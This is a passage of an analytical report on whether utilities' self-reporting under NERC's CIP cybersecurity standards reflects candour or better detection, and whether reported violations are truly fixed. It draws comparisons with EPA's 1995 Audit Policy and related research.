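| September 2011 | 70% | Self-reports, including those made ahead of a scheduled audit, and self-certifications |
| March 2013 | About 70% | Violations that utilities identified themselves |
| January 2020 to November 2024 | About 85% | Self-reports and self-logged violations |
| January to June 2025 | Nearly 80% | Violations that utilities' "detective controls" identified |

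The 2011 definition is broad enough to include self-certifications, which utilities make only when a regulator requests them, so some of those violations might not have come to light otherwise. Texas RE still counts self-certifications as self-identified, along with self-reports, self-logs and the data that utilities submit periodically.

The figure for 2020 to 2024 covers only reports and logs, a narrower definition than the one used for 2011. A narrower definition should produce a lower share, but the share is 15 percentage points higher, so the change in definition probably does not explain the increase.

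The apparent drop to nearly 80% in 2025 might reflect a narrower definition. NERC used the phrase "detective controls" for that figure, which would seem to exclude a violation that a utility learned about by chance, for example from a vendor, and then reported. The figure also covers only six months, and the share may vary from one half-year to the next.

All these figures are shares of the violations found, so they also depend on how many the regulators find. Suppose utilities find 70 violations in a year and regulators find another 30, making the utilities' share 70%. The next year, the utilities could find 70 again and see their share rise to 80% because the regulators found only 17 or 18, or to 100% because the regulators stopped looking.

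This may have happened to some extent. Since 2015, Regional Entities have based the timing and scope of audits on risk instead of fixed cycles, so they may audit some utilities less often. If so, part of the increase since 2011 is due to the change in auditing rather than to utilities being more candid.

### How many reports arrive

Regulators received about 200 new cases a month from all sources in 2011. In the first half of 2025 they received 863, or about 144 a month, which NERC said was similar to the same period of 2024. Based on the shares above, utilities identified about 140 violations a month in 2011 and 115 in 2025. Utilities therefore find a larger share of known violations than in 2011, but probably a smaller number.

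This shows that leniency has not produced a large, lasting increase in reports. It doesn't mean that utilities have become less candid, because FERC retired a group of requirements in 2013, NERC has rewritten the CIP standards several times, and utilities have had years to learn the rules.

The newest annual figures, which RTO Insider reported in March 2026, show that NERC's backlog of violations fell by nearly 50% during 2025. A backlog can shrink because fewer reports arrive or because staff close more cases, so the drop is weak evidence about whether utilities became more willing to report violations.

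WECC found in May 2026 that self-reports in the West under the CIP security standards had risen by 50% in four years, or about 11% a year. It singled out the rules on patches and on the physical protection of computer systems.

Leniency is unlikely to be the main cause of this rise, because FFT had been available since 2011 and compliance exceptions since 2015. Other explanations fit the timing better, although utilities may have taken several years to trust the lenient tracks.

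One complication is that the rules have changed. CIP-003 requires security plans for low-impact systems, the protected computers whose compromise would do the least harm to the grid. In a 2025 update, WECC said that self-reports about these plans had kept increasing since the requirements first applied in 2020. Most of the violations involved inadequate physical security or a failure to manage the risk from temporarily connected devices, such as a technician's laptop.

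Reports should jump after a new rule takes effect, as utilities discover what they have missed, then decline as they correct it. Reports instead rose for five years, perhaps because utilities find the rule hard to follow or are still learning where to look. WECC had also focused its recent monitoring on this area, which would have given utilities another reason to check.

New rules are a less likely explanation for the increase in reports about patches, because WECC's figures for those reports refer to version 6 of the standard, which dates from 2016.

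Another explanation is that some companies now have more equipment to look after. In February 2026, WECC said a growing share of self-reports on the most-reported standards came from companies it rates as a medium risk to the grid. It attributed this to their changing responsibilities, particularly among companies that are rapidly adding solar plants, batteries and similar generators. A company that doubles the number of sites it runs may have twice as many violations even if its staff are as careful as before.

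New registrations will probably also raise the number of reports in later years. WECC processed requests to register 144 new companies with effect from 15 May 2026, when it already oversaw 492 in the United States. The new companies can't have contributed to the 50% increase, because WECC's data end two weeks earlier, but anyone comparing 2027 with 2025 will have to allow for them.

WECC also notes that a single problem can affect several related companies. If a parent company owns ten wind farms through ten subsidiaries and manages them all with the same faulty procedure, regulators may receive ten reports about one mistake. Counting rules can also reduce the number of reports, because a utility files one for each requirement it may have broken. A missed deadline on 60 workstations can therefore appear as a single case.

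### Why a higher count is ambiguous

The number of self-reports depends on three things:

*reports* = *V* × *d* × *c*

Here, *V* is the number of violations, *d* is the share that the utility detects, and *c*, the only one of the three that measures candour, is the share of detected violations that it chooses to report.

Suppose the utilities in a region commit 1,000 violations a year, detect half of them and report 80% of those they detect. Regulators receive 400 reports. If reports rise by 50%, to 600, the utilities may be committing more violations (1,500), which is bad, or detecting a larger share of them (75%), which is good. Greater candor alone can't explain the rise, because reporting every detected violation would produce only 500 reports.

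Greater candour alone can explain a 50% increase in reports only if utilities had been withholding at least a third of the violations they knew about. This is possible in the West, where nobody has published an estimate of the share they reported.

Leniency is meant to raise *c*, and it may raise *d* by making it safer for a utility to look for its own mistakes. It could also raise *V* if utilities spend less on preventing violations that carry no penalty. An increase in reports could result from any of these effects.

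Audits also make it harder to tell whether leniency increased self-reporting, because utilities know when audits are coming. NERC's rules call for a notice of intent to audit 270 days ahead and a formal notification letter 90 days ahead. A utility therefore has about nine months to search its records and report what it finds. These reports still bring violations to light, but they show what a utility does when it expects to be checked. The number of self-reports may therefore rise and fall with the number of audits a Regional Entity schedules each year.

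### Does a high count mean good detection?

NERC looks for large numbers of self-reports and self-logged violations as a sign that utilities have good controls for detecting violations. This is reasonable up to a point, since a utility can't report a violation it hasn't noticed. If two utilities have the same equipment and equally careful staff, the one that reports more is probably better at finding its mistakes.

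A utility with better controls may still report fewer violations, because utilities differ in how many they commit. A utility that commits 100 violations and detects 40% can report 40, while one that commits 30 and detects 90% can report only 27. The second utility's controls may even be the reason it commits fewer violations, because finding a mistake early helps to prevent the next one.

NERC does not rely on this interpretation consistently. It also lists the most-reported standards so that utilities can see which ones may need more attention, although it cautions that high numbers are normal where a rule covers a frequent task. FAC-008, which covers how much power equipment can safely carry, has been among the three most-reported engineering standards for five years. NERC has kept monitoring these violations closely and acting on the risk they pose to the grid, so it evidently regards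 the high count for this standard as a sign of a problem.

Similarly, when medium-risk companies began to account for more of the self-reports, WECC gave them greater scrutiny to make sure they were managing their growing risk. This may well be the right response, but a company that expects more reports to bring more scrutiny has a reason to file fewer.

Evidence from the West also shows that utilities can report many violations while having weak controls. In May 2026, after reviewing utilities' self-certifications for 2025, WECC reported that many had weak controls over the outside companies that help them protect low-impact systems. These controls fall under CIP-003, the standard under which reports about security plans had been increasing since 2020. Utilities that supervised vendors poorly may still have been good at noticing violations in their own work. But a regulator who looked only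 at the rising number of reports could have concluded that utilities were managing this area well.

NERC's claim is therefore best read as applying only to detection. A utility with a high count may be catching many of its mistakes and also making too many.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

The most useful evidence would be how many violations auditors find and what share of them the utility had already reported. Suppose auditors check a random sample of patch deadlines at many utilities and find that the utilities missed 200. If the utilities had already reported 120 of those, they detect and report about 60% of the deadlines they miss.

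Four years later, reports of missed patch deadlines have risen by 50%, and the auditors repeat the exercise. If they again find that utilities reported 60% of the deadlines they missed, the utilities are missing 50% more deadlines than before. If the share has risen to 90%, the utilities are missing the same number but detecting and reporting more of them.

The auditors could also measure detection and candour separately by checking internal records for the 80 missed deadlines that the utilities did not report. If the records show that the utilities knew about 50 of these, they had detected 170 of the 200, or 85%, and reported 120 of those 170, or 71%. This estimate of candour would probably be too high, because a utility that wanted to hide a violation might also avoid recording it.

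Actual audits are not designed for this purpose. Regional Entities concentrate on the utilities and standards that pose the greatest risk, so their findings do not represent violations in general. A fair test would also exclude reports that a utility files after it receives notice of an audit, because they would make it look more candid than it usually is. The gaps that FERC's own audits found in the 2025 fiscal year, summarised by Troutman Pepper Locke, do not show what share of the violations the utilities had missed, or whether they had known about some and not reported them.

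Detection time, the period between the start of a violation and its discovery, would also help. WECC tracks it as a measure of how good a utility's detective controls are, and notes that the typical interval varies by standard and requirement. The utility whose clerk found a former employee's active badge took four days to detect the violation. If reports rise while detection times fall, utilities are probably getting better at finding violations, but if detection times stay the same, an increase in violations becomes more likely.

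Average detection time can be misleading because a better search may first uncover very old violations. Suppose a utility usually finds ten violations a year, each after ten days. It then buys software that also reveals two violations that have each gone unnoticed for 1,000 days. Its average detection time jumps from ten days to 175, even though its controls have improved. The median stays at ten days and better reflects how quickly the utility usually notices a violation. Neither figure includes violations that nobody has found.

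Regulators could also compare the number of reports with the amount of work the rules require. If a utility goes from 200 software products to 300, its regular patch checks increase by 50%, and its missed checks will probably increase by about as much. Reports per 1,000 checks would stay about the same, but the total would rise, and regulators could mistake that for worse compliance or a greater willingness to report.

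NERC could make several of these comparisons with the dates, device counts and other details it already requests in self-reports. The test of candour would be harder, because auditors would have to spend some time on random samples instead of the areas where they expect the most serious problems.

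## Are the reported problems fixed, or only documented?

Utilities almost always make the repairs they promise, as far as regulators' samples can show. Whether the repairs last is much less certain, because NERC's figure for repeat violations excludes minimal-risk cases, which receive most of the leniency.

### What the annual samples found

Every year, FERC and NERC staff check a sample of the violations that Regional Entities have closed as FFT cases or compliance exceptions. They review the evidence in each case to judge whether the utility finished the repair, whether the risk rating was right and whether the case belonged on a lenient track. By the end of August 2024, Regional Entities had closed 3,554 violations as FFT cases and 8,627 as compliance exceptions.

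For the year to September 2022, FERC staff examined 65 cases and concluded that the utilities had adequately fixed the problems in all of them (*Notice of Staff Review of Enforcement Programs*, 2023). The staff agreed with every risk rating and found no material misrepresentations. However, one FFT case should have gone into a spreadsheet penalty notice, and three of the published descriptions were incomplete or had minor errors.

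FERC's staff again found that utilities had made all the repairs in the next year's sample of 62 cases, according to NERC's *Annual Report on the Find, Fix, Track and Report* (2024). This time, the staff also agreed with the choice of track in every case.

| Cases covered | FFT cases checked | Compliance exceptions checked | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year of FFT | 100 of about 820 | None, because the track did not exist | All qualified for FFT, but a few CIP cases lacked a clear root cause |
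| October 2021 to September 2022 | 34 of 223 | 31 of 946 | All repaired, with one case on the wrong track |
| October 2022 to September 2023 | 32 of 173 | 30 of 888 | All repaired, with none on the wrong track |

The sample for the year to September 2024 also revealed no major problems, according to PolicyRisk's *FERC Approves NERC's Electric Grid Enforcement Programs Review* (2025).

Samples of this size can rule out widespread failure but not occasional failure. If utilities had left 5% of the 946 compliance exceptions from 2021–22 unrepaired, a random sample of 31 would miss every unrepaired case about one time in five. Adding the next year's 30 cases lowers that chance to about 4%, so a 5% failure rate across both years is unlikely. But if the rate were 2%, or about 37 cases in two years, both samples would miss all of those cases nearly 30% of the time.

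The staff check about one in six FFT cases but only one in 30 compliance exceptions. NERC's sampling guide sets a minimum sample of 29 cases for any group of 101 to 1,000, so the 888 compliance exceptions need no larger a sample than the 173 FFT cases.

The staff have also seen few of the repairs that seem most likely to go wrong, those the utility had not finished when NERC submitted the case. When they drew their sample for 2022–23, NERC had posted 57 such cases, including 48 compliance exceptions. The sample contained one of the 57.

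NERC's staff gave each Regional Entity separate feedback after that review. They found that most of the cases were consistent with the evidence, but NERC's report does not give the number of inconsistent cases or describe the inconsistencies.

### What proof of a repair leaves out

In the hypothetical case of the patch installed 20 days late, the utility could show a reviewer the workstation's installation record and the new spreadsheet that fills in due dates automatically. This evidence would prove that a technician installed the patch and that somebody changed the spreadsheet, but not that employees still use the spreadsheet a year later or that no other department types its own due dates by hand.

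Evidence that a workstation is fully patched would show little about how secure it is, because it could still have a weak password or a badly configured firewall. The reviewer is checking only whether the utility dealt with the one reported problem.

A penalty case from June 2019 shows how a series of repairs can fail. A company listed as HST had violated a standard outside the CIP group several times since July 2016. Managers added safeguards after each violation, but NERC (2019) described these as "insufficient to correct the situation". Anyone checking a single repair might well have found the new safeguard in place, and only the next violation showed that it was inadequate. Regulators treated management's oversight as an aggravating factor and gave the company no credit for its compliance programme.

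As part of the annual reviews, NERC's staff also told Regional Entities in 2024 to make sure that repairs address the root cause. If the cause is a weak internal control, they said, the utility should add or improve controls that prevent and detect violations. FERC's staff had just found that the root cause was clearly identified in all 62 cases, but a utility can identify the cause correctly and still choose a repair that doesn't remove it.

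The reviewers could learn more by returning to the same utilities two years later. For the late patch, they could check a new sample of patches to see whether the utility installed them on time. This would take longer than reading a case file, but it would test whether the fix worked.

### How often do the problems come back?

Most repairs are fairly quick. NERC reports that 80% were finished within six months, but that is a share of completed repairs and leaves out those still under way. A utility that had repaired 80 of its 100 violations, 64 of them within six months, would score 80% on NERC's measure, although it had repaired only 64% of its violations in that time.

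The real difference is probably much smaller. NERC's November 2024 filing shows that utilities had fixed about 75% of all violations before reporting them or within six months afterwards, so slow repairs are a problem in a minority of cases. NERC says it would take further action, such as contacting utilities, if repair times rose significantly.

Recurrence is harder to judge because NERC counts a repeat violation only if it led to a larger penalty or a harsher enforcement track. Its five-year figure, fewer than 16% of moderate-risk and serious-risk cases, therefore depends partly on how regulators responded to repeats.

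The figure leaves out minimal-risk violations, which made up more than 900 of every 1,000 cases that regulators processed in early 2025. Those 900 might include very few repeats or several hundred.

NERC's figure may omit some repeats even among moderate-risk and serious-risk cases, because compliance exceptions generally do not raise later penalties. Suppose a utility receives a compliance exception for patching an unimportant workstation late, then patches an important server late for the same reason. If the Regional Entity does not treat the second case more harshly because of the first, NERC's figure will not include it as a repeat.

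The information needed for a better measure may already exist. Regional Entities have been able to enter NERC's standard cause codes in Align since late 2023. The codes apply to all tracks, including compliance exceptions. NERC could count how often a utility breaks the same requirement again within, say, three years, and how often the repeat violation has the same cause code as the earlier one.

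This would be especially useful because a quick correction can leave the most common causes in place. Weak preventive controls and poor procedures were behind more than 40% of coded cases, and installing a late patch, for example, does not fix a poor procedure for tracking patches. But the codes describe what went wrong before the repair, so the 40% figure does not measure how many utilities later improved their procedures.

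In a filing on how FERC should assess its performance, NERC (2025) instead proposed measuring how efficiently it handles cases, by comparing the number of violations submitted each year with the number processed and tracking how long compliance exceptions take. Regional Entities could do well on both measures by quickly closing cases about the same utility's late patches every year. NERC also proposed tracking whether Regional Entities review internal controls during audits and other monitoring, which comes closer to measuring whether repairs last.

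### Do the lenient tracks reward paperwork?

The most common complaint is that utilities and regulators spend too much time writing up trivial lapses. FERC Commissioner Cheryl LaFleur made a version of this complaint in 2015, and NERC largely conceded the point in 2024 when it proposed shorter templates for minimal-risk cases.

However, these write-ups are probably a small part of the total paperwork under the CIP standards. FERC puts the annual cost of reporting and record-keeping at about $64 million for 1,492 US companies, or roughly $43,000 and 560 hours per company, according to PolicyRisk's *Cyber Shields for Power Grid Get Routine Three-Year Extension*. RTO Insider reported about 800 violations for the five main CIP standards in 2025. If utilities took 40 hours to write up each one, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be 32,000 hours, or about 4% of FERC's total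 of 833,369 hours. Utilities would have to do most of the remaining work even if they never broke a rule, because they have to keep records that prove compliance.

Shorter templates should therefore help with the backlog of cases, but they will do little to reduce the overall burden of the CIP standards.

A more serious criticism is that a utility can satisfy the regulator with a narrow fix. If it removes one former employee's badge and reminds managers to tell the badge office about resignations, it can report a fix, but the next manager may still forget. NERC replies that its approach encourages utilities to address root causes and add controls that make a repeat less likely. Its feedback to the Regional Entities suggests that utilities do not always do this. HST's repairs also failed, and its case ended in a penalty, so the lenient tracks are not solely to blame.

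The tracks could also encourage utilities to understate risk, because a minimal rating can bring a compliance exception, which leaves the utility with a cleaner record than an FFT case. The regulators' best reply is that FERC's staff agreed with the risk rating in every case they sampled from 2021–22 and 2022–23. This check is stronger than the routine 60-day review because the staff also looked at supporting evidence. But they were judging violations that a utility or regulator had found and described, so they could not detect a utility that reported one late patch when it had missed ten.

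Closing cases individually can also hide a pattern. Each late patch may look harmless in its own short summary, even if the same utility has had 15 of them. Regional Entities can see all of a utility's cases and are supposed to look for wider risks. Outsiders usually can't tell which cases belong to the same utility, because the public versions of CIP cases omit the utility's name.

Michael Mabee, a campaigner for grid security, argued in *Motion to Intervene* (2019) that this secrecy allowed NERC to "conceal the ineffectiveness of their regulatory regime". He wanted FERC to release the names and settlement agreements in 192 enforcement dockets. In *Reply Comments* (2019), he also asked FERC to review a penalty settlement to ensure it was in the public interest. Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the same utilities keep breaking the same rules, though it does not prove that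 enforcement is ineffective.

The utility consultant Tom Alrich accepted that NERC had to protect information that could help an attacker, but pointed out that heavy redaction makes it hard for other utilities to learn from the mistakes in a case (Alrich (2019), in *A new record!*). Publishing cases was supposed to make this learning possible.

More broadly, NERC argues that utilities are more willing to check their own compliance and report what they find if they know that a lower-risk violation will not lead to a penalty. That is plausible, but the numbers of self-reports do not clearly show that it has happened.

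### The $10 million penalty of 2019

On 25 January 2019, NERC filed a $10 million penalty for 127 CIP violations by a group of related companies. The previous record for security violations was $2.7 million, which NERC had set the year before (Steptoe's *As Cyberattacks Loom, So Does Regulators' Increased Scrutiny of Utilities' Cybersecurity Systems*). NERC did not name the companies, but news organisations identified them as part of Duke Energy, which serves more than 7 million electricity customers.

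The company had reported most of the violations itself. Auditors alone found more than a dozen, according to E&E News' *Grid regulator hits utility with record $10M fine*, so self-reports accounted for at most 114 of the 127. GlobalSpec's *Utility hit with record fine for cybersecurity violations* gives the risk ratings:

| Risk level | Violations | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52 | 41% |
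| Moderate | 62 | 49% |
| Serious | 13 | 10% |

A company with a good record that reported any one of the 52 minimal-risk violations could probably have received a compliance exception. But NERC concluded that the 127 violations "collectively posed a serious risk" to the power system. In a passage quoted by HSToday, NERC explained that many had lasted a long time, involved multiple instances or reflected repeated failures to take security precautions. The law firm Reed Smith (2019) concluded from the case that the number of violations can itself create a serious risk, even when each one is less serious.

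The failures affected many parts of the security programme. The company had not kept an accurate inventory of its protected systems, followed its own procedures for configuration changes or provided annual security training. Some violations involved poor vetting of software updates or firewall settings that could have let outsiders into its networks. CIO Dive reported that the violations occurred between 2015 and 2018 and that it was unclear whether hackers had ever gained access.

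NERC blamed much of this on a "lack of management engagement, support, and accountability", according to E&E News. Alrich's summary of the filing also lists deficient documents, training and implementation, poor communication between levels of management, and business units that were unclear about who was responsible for which tasks.

Fixing violations one at a time would not have solved these problems. If two departments each think the other is responsible for a set of firewalls, correcting one firewall setting doesn't settle who is responsible. The company agreed to create a central department to oversee CIP compliance, involve senior leaders more, invest in company-wide tools for tasks such as managing configurations, hire more security and compliance staff, and hold annual compliance drills.

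Besides facing a large penalty, the company also had to document how it had fixed each violation and how the fix would prevent a repeat. Alrich joked that this document would be about three times as long as the penalty notice, which ran to more than 700 pages.

The case is strong evidence that self-reporting does not guarantee good security, since a company can report most of its lapses while its managers fail to address the causes. The case also supports the worry about patterns, because 52 of the violations looked minor on their own. But regulators eventually identified the pattern and imposed a record penalty, so the case is a better argument for examining a utility's cases together than for penalising every minor violation.

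In another penalty case that year, a company's violations also shared a cause. They involved personnel and training, configuration changes, vulnerability assessments and the protection of information. According to NERC's *Notice of Penalty* (2019), the company reviewed the extent and causes of each violation, and the root cause of them all was inadequate processes and procedures. A regulator that considered only the training violation might have accepted a new training course as a sufficient fix.

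NERC proposed a $356,000 penalty in 2019 for a physical security failure that lasted 13 months and posed a serious risk. The company reported the violation itself but received no credit because it had waited too long, according to Crowell & Moring's *Delayed Self-Report and Poor Internal Controls Lead to Greater Penalties* (2019).

### What FERC's own auditors still find

FERC's staff have audited several utilities under the CIP standards each year since fiscal year 2016. They interview employees, watch them carry out procedures, inspect equipment and test samples of records. Audits can therefore uncover violations that a utility has missed or chosen not to report, which the annual review of closed cases cannot do.

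FERC announced in 2023 that most of the protections its staff examined met the requirements but that potential violations and security risks remained, and it repeated this in 2024. The 2025 and 2026 audits had the same general result. Because the staff do not publish the number of violations, it is impossible to tell whether compliance is improving.

FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) describes some more worrying cases, in which utilities relied on outside companies. One utility had hired a contractor to make sure that its firewall rules were up to date and necessary, but the contractor did not do the work and the utility failed to check. As a result, the firewall allowed unnecessary connections in and out of the network. Another utility relied on a vendor to test its physical access system every 24 months, and the vendor missed the deadline. A third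 had handed most of its compliance programme to an outside company without overseeing the work.

These utilities could have had contracts and written procedures that looked adequate, so it matters that the auditors checked whether anyone had done the work. The problem also extends beyond the companies FERC audited, since WECC found weak oversight of outside companies at many western utilities in 2026.

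FERC's auditors also found that some companies had underestimated the importance of their control centres. The CIP standards divide computer systems into low, medium and high impact, with stricter rules for the higher categories. A control centre belongs in the medium category or higher if it runs generators with a combined capacity of at least 1,500 megawatts in one interconnection, a large region whose power plants are synchronised. Some companies had left small generators on local distribution networks out of this total. The auditors found companies running more than 500 of these generators, with a combined capacity above 1,700 megavolt-amperes (roughly comparable to megawatts).

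FERC staff explained in 2017 that such generators count towards the threshold, and warned in 2024 about companies treating parts of one control centre as separate centres. The 2026 audits found a further variation, in which affiliates and outside companies controlled several operators' generators from one place, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. Together the generators met the criteria for medium impact, but each operator had rated itself as low impact. FERC does not name the companies it audits, so it is unclear whether any of them had made similar mistakes before, but years of published advice have not eliminated this type of error.

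Not every audit finding points to poor security. Two companies in the 2025 audits used cloud services for functions such as controlling physical access or verifying logins, and could not demonstrate that they complied with the CIP standards. Neither had a written agreement on who was responsible for security, which is a real weakness. But FERC's staff acknowledged that the standards predate cloud services and give utilities no clear way to show compliance. For example, a utility may be unable to confirm background checks on a cloud provider's employees. NERC is revising the standards to address this, but until it finishes, a utility could move to a more secure service and still violate them.

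The 2026 audits also covered artificial intelligence tools in networks subject to the CIP standards. Companies generally controlled the tools' access to protected systems and information, but in different ways.

The audits show that even a candid utility can fail to report a violation, because its controls can catch a missed deadline only if it knows that the deadline applies. Suppose the utility in the late-patch case had wrongly rated its control centre as low impact. The 35-day patching deadlines do not apply to low-impact systems, so the utility would have had no reason to compare due dates with installation dates. It would have reported nothing, and the annual sample of closed cases could not have included the violation.

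Companies can also be missing from the system. The 2026 audits found new solar, wind or battery plants operating commercially before their owners had registered with NERC, because the owners misunderstood or did not know when they had to register. One company operated above the size threshold for more than a year before it registered.

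## What happened when other regulators rewarded self-reporting?

Other regulators that rewarded self-reporting received many reports, but in the most-studied programme, the reports mainly concerned minor violations. Some evidence also suggests that companies with good records had fewer accidents after they started reporting. This evidence is better than the evidence about utilities because researchers could compare companies that disclosed violations with similar ones that did not. Most of it concerns the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which lowered fines for self-reported violations in 1995.

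### The terms of EPA's Audit Policy

By the early 1990s, several companies, including Coors in Colorado, had faced large fines after telling regulators about pollution they had only just discovered. Some states responded by making companies' self-audit documents confidential, and many of them also gave immunity to companies that reported and fixed their violations. EPA thought these laws went too far and threatened to take regulatory powers away from states that adopted them. It responded to the problem with a narrower policy of its own, the Audit Policy.

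EPA divides a fine into two parts. One part recovers what the company gained by breaking the rule, such as the cost of a filter it did not install. The other, which EPA calls the "gravity" component, is the punishment. Under the Audit Policy, EPA waives the whole punishment if the company found the violation through a systematic auditing programme, and 75% of it if the company found it another way.

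*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) lists the other conditions. The company must report the violation within 21 days of discovering it, without prompting from the government or a private plaintiff. It must fix the problem within 60 days, take steps to prevent a repeat and cooperate with EPA. Violations do not qualify if they are repeated or if they caused or could cause serious harm.

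Suppose a company saved $40,000 by breaking a rule, and EPA would normally charge it that amount plus a $60,000 punishment. If the company reports the violation, it pays $40,000 if it found the violation through a systematic audit and $55,000 if it found it by chance. A utility whose violation ends as a compliance exception pays nothing.

Industry critics complained that the Audit Policy was only a guideline for officials, so a company that reported its own violation had no enforceable right to a reduced penalty. They were also unsure when EPA would seek criminal charges.

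### Mostly missing paperwork

EPA pointed to the number of disclosures as evidence that the policy worked. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities.

The details were less impressive. In 1998, an EPA newsletter highlighted 600 violations at 314 facilities. Of these, 511 arose because the telephone company GTE had not told the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. The other 89 were missing plans for diesel spills. EPA then reached agreements with ten more telecommunications companies over 1,300 violations, which were also mostly failures to report.

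To find out whether these cases were typical, Pfaff and Sanchirico obtained EPA's files on 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, which covered about 3,400 violations. They compared these violations with more than 20,000 that EPA had handled through ordinary enforcement in the same years.

Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations under the Audit Policy, but only 17% of those under ordinary enforcement. Failure to notify the authorities about potential chemical hazards accounted for 58% of the Audit Policy violations and almost none of the others. In EPA's ordinary administrative cases, the most common violation was discharging pollutants into water without permission.

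Missing paperwork can be dangerous because, for example, firefighters need to know what chemicals are inside a burning warehouse. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore also compared the fines that EPA proposed before applying any discount, as a rough measure of how serious each violation was. The average was $5,674 per violation under the Audit Policy, $17,800 in ordinary administrative cases and $527,236 in cases that went to court. These proposed fines were usually lower under the Audit Policy even when companies had broken the same section of the same law.

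These data have some weaknesses. EPA had no recorded fine for about half of the ordinary cases, and three very large disclosures supplied 1,493 of the 3,400 Audit Policy violations. But the large disclosures do not explain the main result, because reporting failures still made up more than 70% of the Audit Policy cases when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case.

### Why companies disclosed minor violations

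The way EPA calculates the discount may explain part of this pattern. Suppose the full fine is *F*, the punishment is a fraction *x* of it, and EPA has a probability *p* of discovering the violation by itself. A company that reports pays *F*(1 − *x*), while one that stays silent pays *pF* on average. Reporting is cheaper if

*x* > 1 − *p*

If EPA would discover one violation in ten, reporting saves a company money on average only if the punitive part makes up more than 90% of the fine, regardless of the fine's size.

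Paperwork violations easily pass this test, because a company saves little by not filing a form. GTE had gained only $52,264 from its violations, and EPA waived a punishment of $2.38 million, or 98% of the total, so confessing was worthwhile for GTE even if its chance of being caught was only 3%. By contrast, a factory that saved $500,000 by not replacing its pollution controls, and faced a further $500,000 as punishment, would benefit from confessing only if its chance of being caught was above 50%.

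Pfaff and Sanchirico had a breakdown of the fine for only seven other Audit Policy cases. In five of them, the company's gain made up 2% of the fine or less. This fits the explanation, but seven cases are too few to confirm it.

They suggested several other explanations:

- **Decoys:** a company might disclose hundreds of minor violations to satisfy the regulator and distract it from a major one.
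- **Search costs:** it may be cheaper to check for a missing form than for a leak. Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 possible leak points at its facilities in Texas.
- **Private lawsuits:** many environmental laws let citizens sue polluters, who may therefore be reluctant to admit to illegal emissions. A reporting failure that the company has disclosed and corrected generally can't lead to such a suit.

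The data also leave out companies that found a serious problem and fixed it without telling EPA. Pfaff and Sanchirico pointed out that such fixes might well count as a regulatory success, although the Audit Policy gives no credit for them. Self-auditing may therefore have achieved more than the disclosures show.

### Do inspections prompt companies to disclose?

If companies report because they fear discovery, those that regulators watch more closely should disclose more. Researchers disagree about whether they do.

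*Corporate self policing and the environment* compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that EPA had caught breaking environmental law. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement made companies more likely to use the policy. Large companies used it more than small ones, and mainly to disclose violations of reporting requirements.

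By contrast, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them.

The choice of comparison group may explain the disagreement. Regulators often catch violators by inspecting them, so a sample of caught companies probably contains many that regulators were already watching. If inspections prompted some companies to confess and exposed others, both groups would have been inspected often, and comparing them could miss the effect. So Short and Toffel's result is probably the better guide to whether scrutiny encourages disclosure. But regulators may inspect companies that have more violations to disclose, so some of the link Short and Toffel found may have nothing to do with fear of inspection.

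### Did companies improve after disclosing?

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better and improved their environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement resources away from these companies, and Toffel and Short concluded that the companies had earned the reduced scrutiny.

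An earlier version of the analysis covered nearly 20,000 facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, of which 688 had disclosed a violation. It matched each of the 688 with facilities in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in the previous two years. The main outcome was the number of unplanned releases of toxic chemicals, which regular audits might prevent by revealing a worn tank or an untrained operator.

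After disclosing, facilities had about 20% fewer unplanned releases than expected from matched facilities, and 17% fewer inspections. The benefits went mainly to facilities with no recent citations for violations, which had 23% fewer releases after disclosing. Facilities with recent citations showed no clear improvement, and regulators did not inspect them any less.

Regulators thus seem to have distinguished fairly well between companies that deserved lighter treatment and those that did not. They had no formal rule for doing so, since EPA did not promise fewer inspections in return for disclosure, and its staff disagreed about how to interpret a disclosure. One inspector said she would be less suspicious of a company that reported itself. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a company that makes one mistake probably makes others.

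It is less certain that the Audit Policy caused the improvement. A factory that hires a better environmental manager may start disclosing violations and maintaining its tanks, and matching factories on past inspections would not rule this out. The facilities also reported their own releases, so the results depend on the honesty of those reports.

Other research is less encouraging. Work from Stretesky's EPA-funded project, *Identifying Methods for Improving The Effectiveness of Audit Policies and Laws*, tracked toxic emissions from 178 facilities in the chemical industry. Emissions changed in much the same way whether or not a facility had used the audit policy, and formal enforcement action was the best predictor of a reduction.

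These findings can be partly reconciled. A factory's total emissions include routine releases that may be legal, and an audit that checks for violations gives the factory little reason to reduce them. Accidental releases are more likely to fall when a company looks for faults. The smaller sample could also have missed a modest effect.

### A laboratory test

Companies decide whether to disclose, so it is hard to separate the effect of a discount from the qualities of the companies that accept it. *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations* (Murphy and Stranlund, 2005) avoided this problem by having the same people make decisions under different rules.

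In one experiment, 180 students at the University of Massachusetts each chose their probability of having an accident, from 5% to 95%, and earned less for choosing a lower one. The accident itself cost the student nothing, but there was a 60% chance of an audit and a $2.50 fine if the audit uncovered an accident. An undisclosed accident therefore cost $1.50 on average.

The students first made this choice without the option to disclose. They then faced six other versions in which they could commit to disclosing any accident in return for a smaller but certain fine. In three of these versions they learned for free whether they had had an accident, while in the other three they had to pay 20 cents to find out, much as a company pays for a self-audit.

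The table shows the estimated results for all 180 students in five of the seven versions.

| Option to disclose | Fine for a disclosed accident | Accidents | Audits needed | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 92 | 108 | 55 |
| Students know for free | $2.35 | 83 | 96 | 58 |
| Students know for free | $1.50 | 91 | 82 | 72 |
| Students know for free | $0.97 | 112 | 61 | 98 |
| Students pay to find out | $0.97 | 99 | 73 | 82 |

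The $1.50 fine for disclosing an accident equalled what students would pay on average if they stayed silent. It worked as economic theory predicts, and students disclosed nearly half of their accidents without becoming less careful. The number of audits fell by about a quarter, because students who disclosed an accident did not need to be audited.

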